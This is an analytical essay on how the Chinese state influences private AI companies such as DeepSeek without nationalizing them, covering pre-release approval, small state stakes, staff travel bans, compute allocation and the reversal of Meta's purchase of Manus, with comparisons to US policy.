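The US government struggled to direct one uncooperative AI company. The Chinese state has far more power over its AI companies, most of which are private, yet it has not nationalized any of the leading ones. The Cairo Review calls this approach "state steering", in which officials have so many ways to influence a company that they seldom need to own it.

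### Party committees and special shares

The Communist Party's rules call for a party organization in any company where three or more party members work. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. A private company's party organization has no formal right to do this. It mostly recruits members, organizes political study and keeps in touch with officials. The Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since May 2025, promises private companies fair treatment but gives the party organizations inside them a role in political guidance.

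Party committees inside companies probably matter most when a company is in trouble. In 2018 regulators closed a popular joke app owned by ByteDance, which now also makes AI models. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, apologized publicly and promised to strengthen the party's work inside the company. There seems to be no public example of a party committee deciding which AI model to train, though such a decision could easily stay secret.

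State bodies can also buy very small stakes that carry special rights. In 2021, a company backed by the internet regulator took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The purpose of that stake was mainly to control news and video.

The nearest equivalent for AI dates from June 2026, when DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI start-up, first took money from outside investors. They had to invest through a partnership managed by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years. According to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, the one exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which invested directly and kept its votes. The fund invested 1 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion, which gave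 it roughly 0.25% of the company. That stake is too small to outvote anyone, but the fund can probably get information about DeepSeek that the other investors can't.

### Approval before release

Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Under a technical guideline from 2024, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, many of them political, and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. The second requirement stops companies from passing with a model that refuses every question.

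This approval requirement lets the state veto a release, which the US government has done only through improvised measures. But the rules exempt research and services that the Chinese public can't use, so a company doesn't need this approval to train a model.

In mid-2026 officials considered tighter controls. The commerce ministry spent about a month talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. According to *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026), the limits could cover both open and closed models, but might apply only to future models and might never take effect. Officials also discussed restricting who can fund AI start-ups and treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence.

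### Staff and foreign buyers

China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, some university researchers and managers of state companies. In 2026 it began requiring leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad. On 15 September, new rules allowed exit bans on people officials consider a danger to "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

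Later that month, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed approval to travel abroad, even for a short holiday. 吳 (2026) notes in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* that this is not a complete ban. It's unclear how many families the requirement covers, but it goes well beyond an American security clearance, which people can avoid by taking a different job.

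The state can also undo the sale of an AI company to a foreign buyer, even after the company has moved its headquarters out of China. Manus, which makes an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports, began in China, then moved to Singapore in 2025 and laid off its Chinese staff. Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion. China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, reportedly ordered Meta to reverse the purchase on security grounds (Telecompaper's *Manus to separate from Meta following China adjudication*). In August 2026 Manus told users that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of their data (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026)).

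### Money and computing power

State investors supplied about 2% of the money in DeepSeek's June 2026 funding round and about 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) it raised that October, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The new state investors included the telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom.

The October investors' partnership owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to company records cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. If state investors own 27% of that partnership, they indirectly own about 4.7% of DeepSeek. The national fund's first stake brings the state's total to about 5%, the same percentage that Altman reportedly suggested for the US government. A stake of that size probably gives the state little formal power, especially if the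 October investors also gave up their votes.

*How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes a debate about how to balance risk and innovation now that state money is so common in Chinese technology. A fund manager who has to explain every loss to officials may well avoid the unusual, uncertain projects that a private investor would try.

Control of computing power may give the state more influence over AI companies than owning shares does. The Cairo Review reports that officials have pressed the big state-owned companies to build more computing capacity, and that China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 includes government purchases of computing services and a national system for monitoring and allocating capacity. Officials can also decide which chips a private company buys. In September 2025 the internet regulator reportedly told companies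 including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. But DeepSeek is building its own large data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), so it won't rely entirely on the state's computers.

### Military use of open models

China's policy of military-civil fusion calls for the armed forces to use civilian technology and for civilian companies to help them. A 2017 law requires organizations to cooperate with intelligence work. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had presented a military vehicle that February that could drive itself using DeepSeek's AI.

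This doesn't show that DeepSeek worked on the vehicle. Norinco could have downloaded a DeepSeek model, because the company publishes its models' weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use them for almost anything. An American official said in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, but the government did not publish its evidence. The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese AI companies were deeply involved in the country's arms industry, and noted that American agencies openly use American models.

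Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over whether the company could restrict military uses of its model. Open release settles that question in the military's favor, because an army that has the weights doesn't need the company's permission. A company that wanted to forbid some uses would have to keep its model closed, and in China it would then have to refuse a request from the state.

### DeepSeek's decision rights

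The six decision rights show how uneven the state's control of one company is.

| Decision | Who decided in late 2026 | What the state could do at short notice |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to train a model | DeepSeek | Restrict its chips or electricity, or tell it to stop |
| Who sees it before release | The regulator tests the public chatbot; otherwise DeepSeek decides | Demand early access to the model itself |
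| Whether to release it | The state for a public service in China; DeepSeek for open weights | Forbid open release or foreign access |
| Who may use it, and for what | The state sets rules for services in China; anyone with the weights can do as they like | Tighten those rules, but not recall copies already abroad |
| Who works on it | DeepSeek hires; the state approves foreign travel by key staff | Ban individuals from leaving |
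| Who gets the profits | Mostly Liang and private investors, after tax | Fine the company or block its funding |

The only powers the state clearly holds over DeepSeek are a veto over the company's public services in China and control over staff travel. It leaves research, hiring and most of the profits to the company. But the state could take nearly all the other powers within weeks, and DeepSeek would have little hope of stopping it in court. In November 2020, for example, regulators halted the initial public offering of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start.

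### Are the companies arms of the state?

In *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, Schneier and Sanders (2023) wrote that China was betting on "a handpicked set of giant companies" widely regarded as an extension of the state. They said the government had told two of these companies, Alibaba and Huawei, to make products that support surveillance. China had named an official "national team" for AI in 2017, which included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

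DeepSeek doesn't fit this description well. It did not exist in 2017, and Liang funded it himself until 2026. People expected a big state chip fund to lead its first funding round, but *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang kept control by putting in about 20 billion yuan of his own. He told investors that DeepSeek cared only about making its models more intelligent. He also promised to keep releasing open models, and DeepSeek's managers said that research would come before short-term profit, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). A state that wanted quick industrial results might have preferred the opposite priorities.

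These companies also compete for customers, staff and investors. In June 2026 the start-up Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, was worth $95 billion, DeepSeek $59 billion and Moonshot $30 billion. The companies sometimes get into trouble with the authorities. In September the internet regulator was reportedly investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' questions to Anthropic's Claude (InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026)). Officials would probably not have needed a month of meetings about foreign access if they had already been deciding which models companies released.

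But none of this shows that a Chinese company could refuse the state something it badly wanted. Chinese AI companies make most of their own decisions, but with the state's permission. DeepSeek has chosen freely where its choices suited the government, or at least didn't bother it. Open models, for example, brought China customers and prestige around the world. Cases where a company and the state wanted different things are better tests, and in those of Ant and Manus the state got its way.

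### Does rivalry make the two systems converge?

One argument is that Chinese control will push the United States to copy it. If Beijing can guard its researchers, allocate chips and give its army any model it wants, American officials may fear that relying on private companies will leave the United States behind. Each government may also mistake the other's precautions for preparations for conflict. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as proof that Washington would not let a company's values override national security. Many American analysts think China's AI companies are already effectively nationalized. These beliefs give each side a reason to tighten its own control, which further alarms the other.

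The events of 2026 partly support this, although the clearest influence went from the United States to China. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos alarmed DeepSeek into seeking outside money. Mythos also made Chinese officials more anxious to protect their own models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The talks about foreign access took place at about the time Washington cut foreigners off from Fable 5. American measures copied from China are harder to find. The United States has its own tradition of export controls and defence contracts, and China's travel limits seem to be more a response to losing people and companies like Manus than to anything Washington did.

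The American and Chinese governments are becoming more alike in their goals than in their powers. Both want early knowledge of powerful models and some say over who abroad can use them. But Anthropic could sue the Pentagon, criticize it in the newspapers and win much of its case, and an American court would probably soon block an order requiring researchers' children to get permission before going on holiday.

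People who want light regulation draw the opposite lesson, that America's advantage lies in leaving its companies free. Senator Cruz, for example, praises the government's hands-off approach to the internet. Some support for this view comes, surprisingly, from China, whose most admired AI company grew up with almost no state money. According to the Cairo Review, the main danger for Beijing is "over-steering", in which controls gradually drive away talent and discourage experiments.

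American companies have more money and better chips, so their lead doesn't prove that companies do better without state control. US export controls helped keep those chips from China, which shows that a government can strengthen its companies by restricting trade without interfering in their research.

A country that controls its AI companies can also lose foreign customers. A business in Brazil or Germany that saw Washington switch off Fable 5 has a reason to prefer an open Chinese model that nobody can withdraw. China would lose this advantage if it restricted its best models. Most Chinese AI companies release open weights, and The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) notes that limits would upend the strategy that made them successful abroad. Both governments have a commercial reason to limit their control, but it may not matter much in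 a crisis.

### A power that Beijing has mostly not used

The Chinese government has left the country's leading AI companies in private hands. This is hard to reconcile with the strategic-value argument, because three of the argument's five premises hold more firmly in China than in the United States. The government recognized AI's value in time, publishing a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 in 2017, years before ChatGPT. It had the legal power to take over the companies, since the constitution lets it take private property in the public interest with compensation. And no Chinese company could have resisted for long.

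Beijing has not taken over China's AI companies, most likely because it could get what it wanted without running them and feared that running them would slow them down. If so, the argument that governments will take control of AI is weakest in its claims that they need full control and that they could keep the work going after a takeover. But the Chinese example is less reassuring for American companies than it looks, since Beijing can do without ownership partly because it has so many other powers. A government with fewer powers might find in an emergency that ownership was the only way to get what it wanted.

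Beijing's restraint may not last either. The Cairo Review essay lists several things that could end it, including a company that became indispensable and ignored official guidance, a serious AI accident, a war over Taiwan, and an American breakthrough that left China relying on companies whose interests differed from the state's. Even then, according to the essay, officials would probably try stricter licences, compulsory access and control of computing power before taking over a company.
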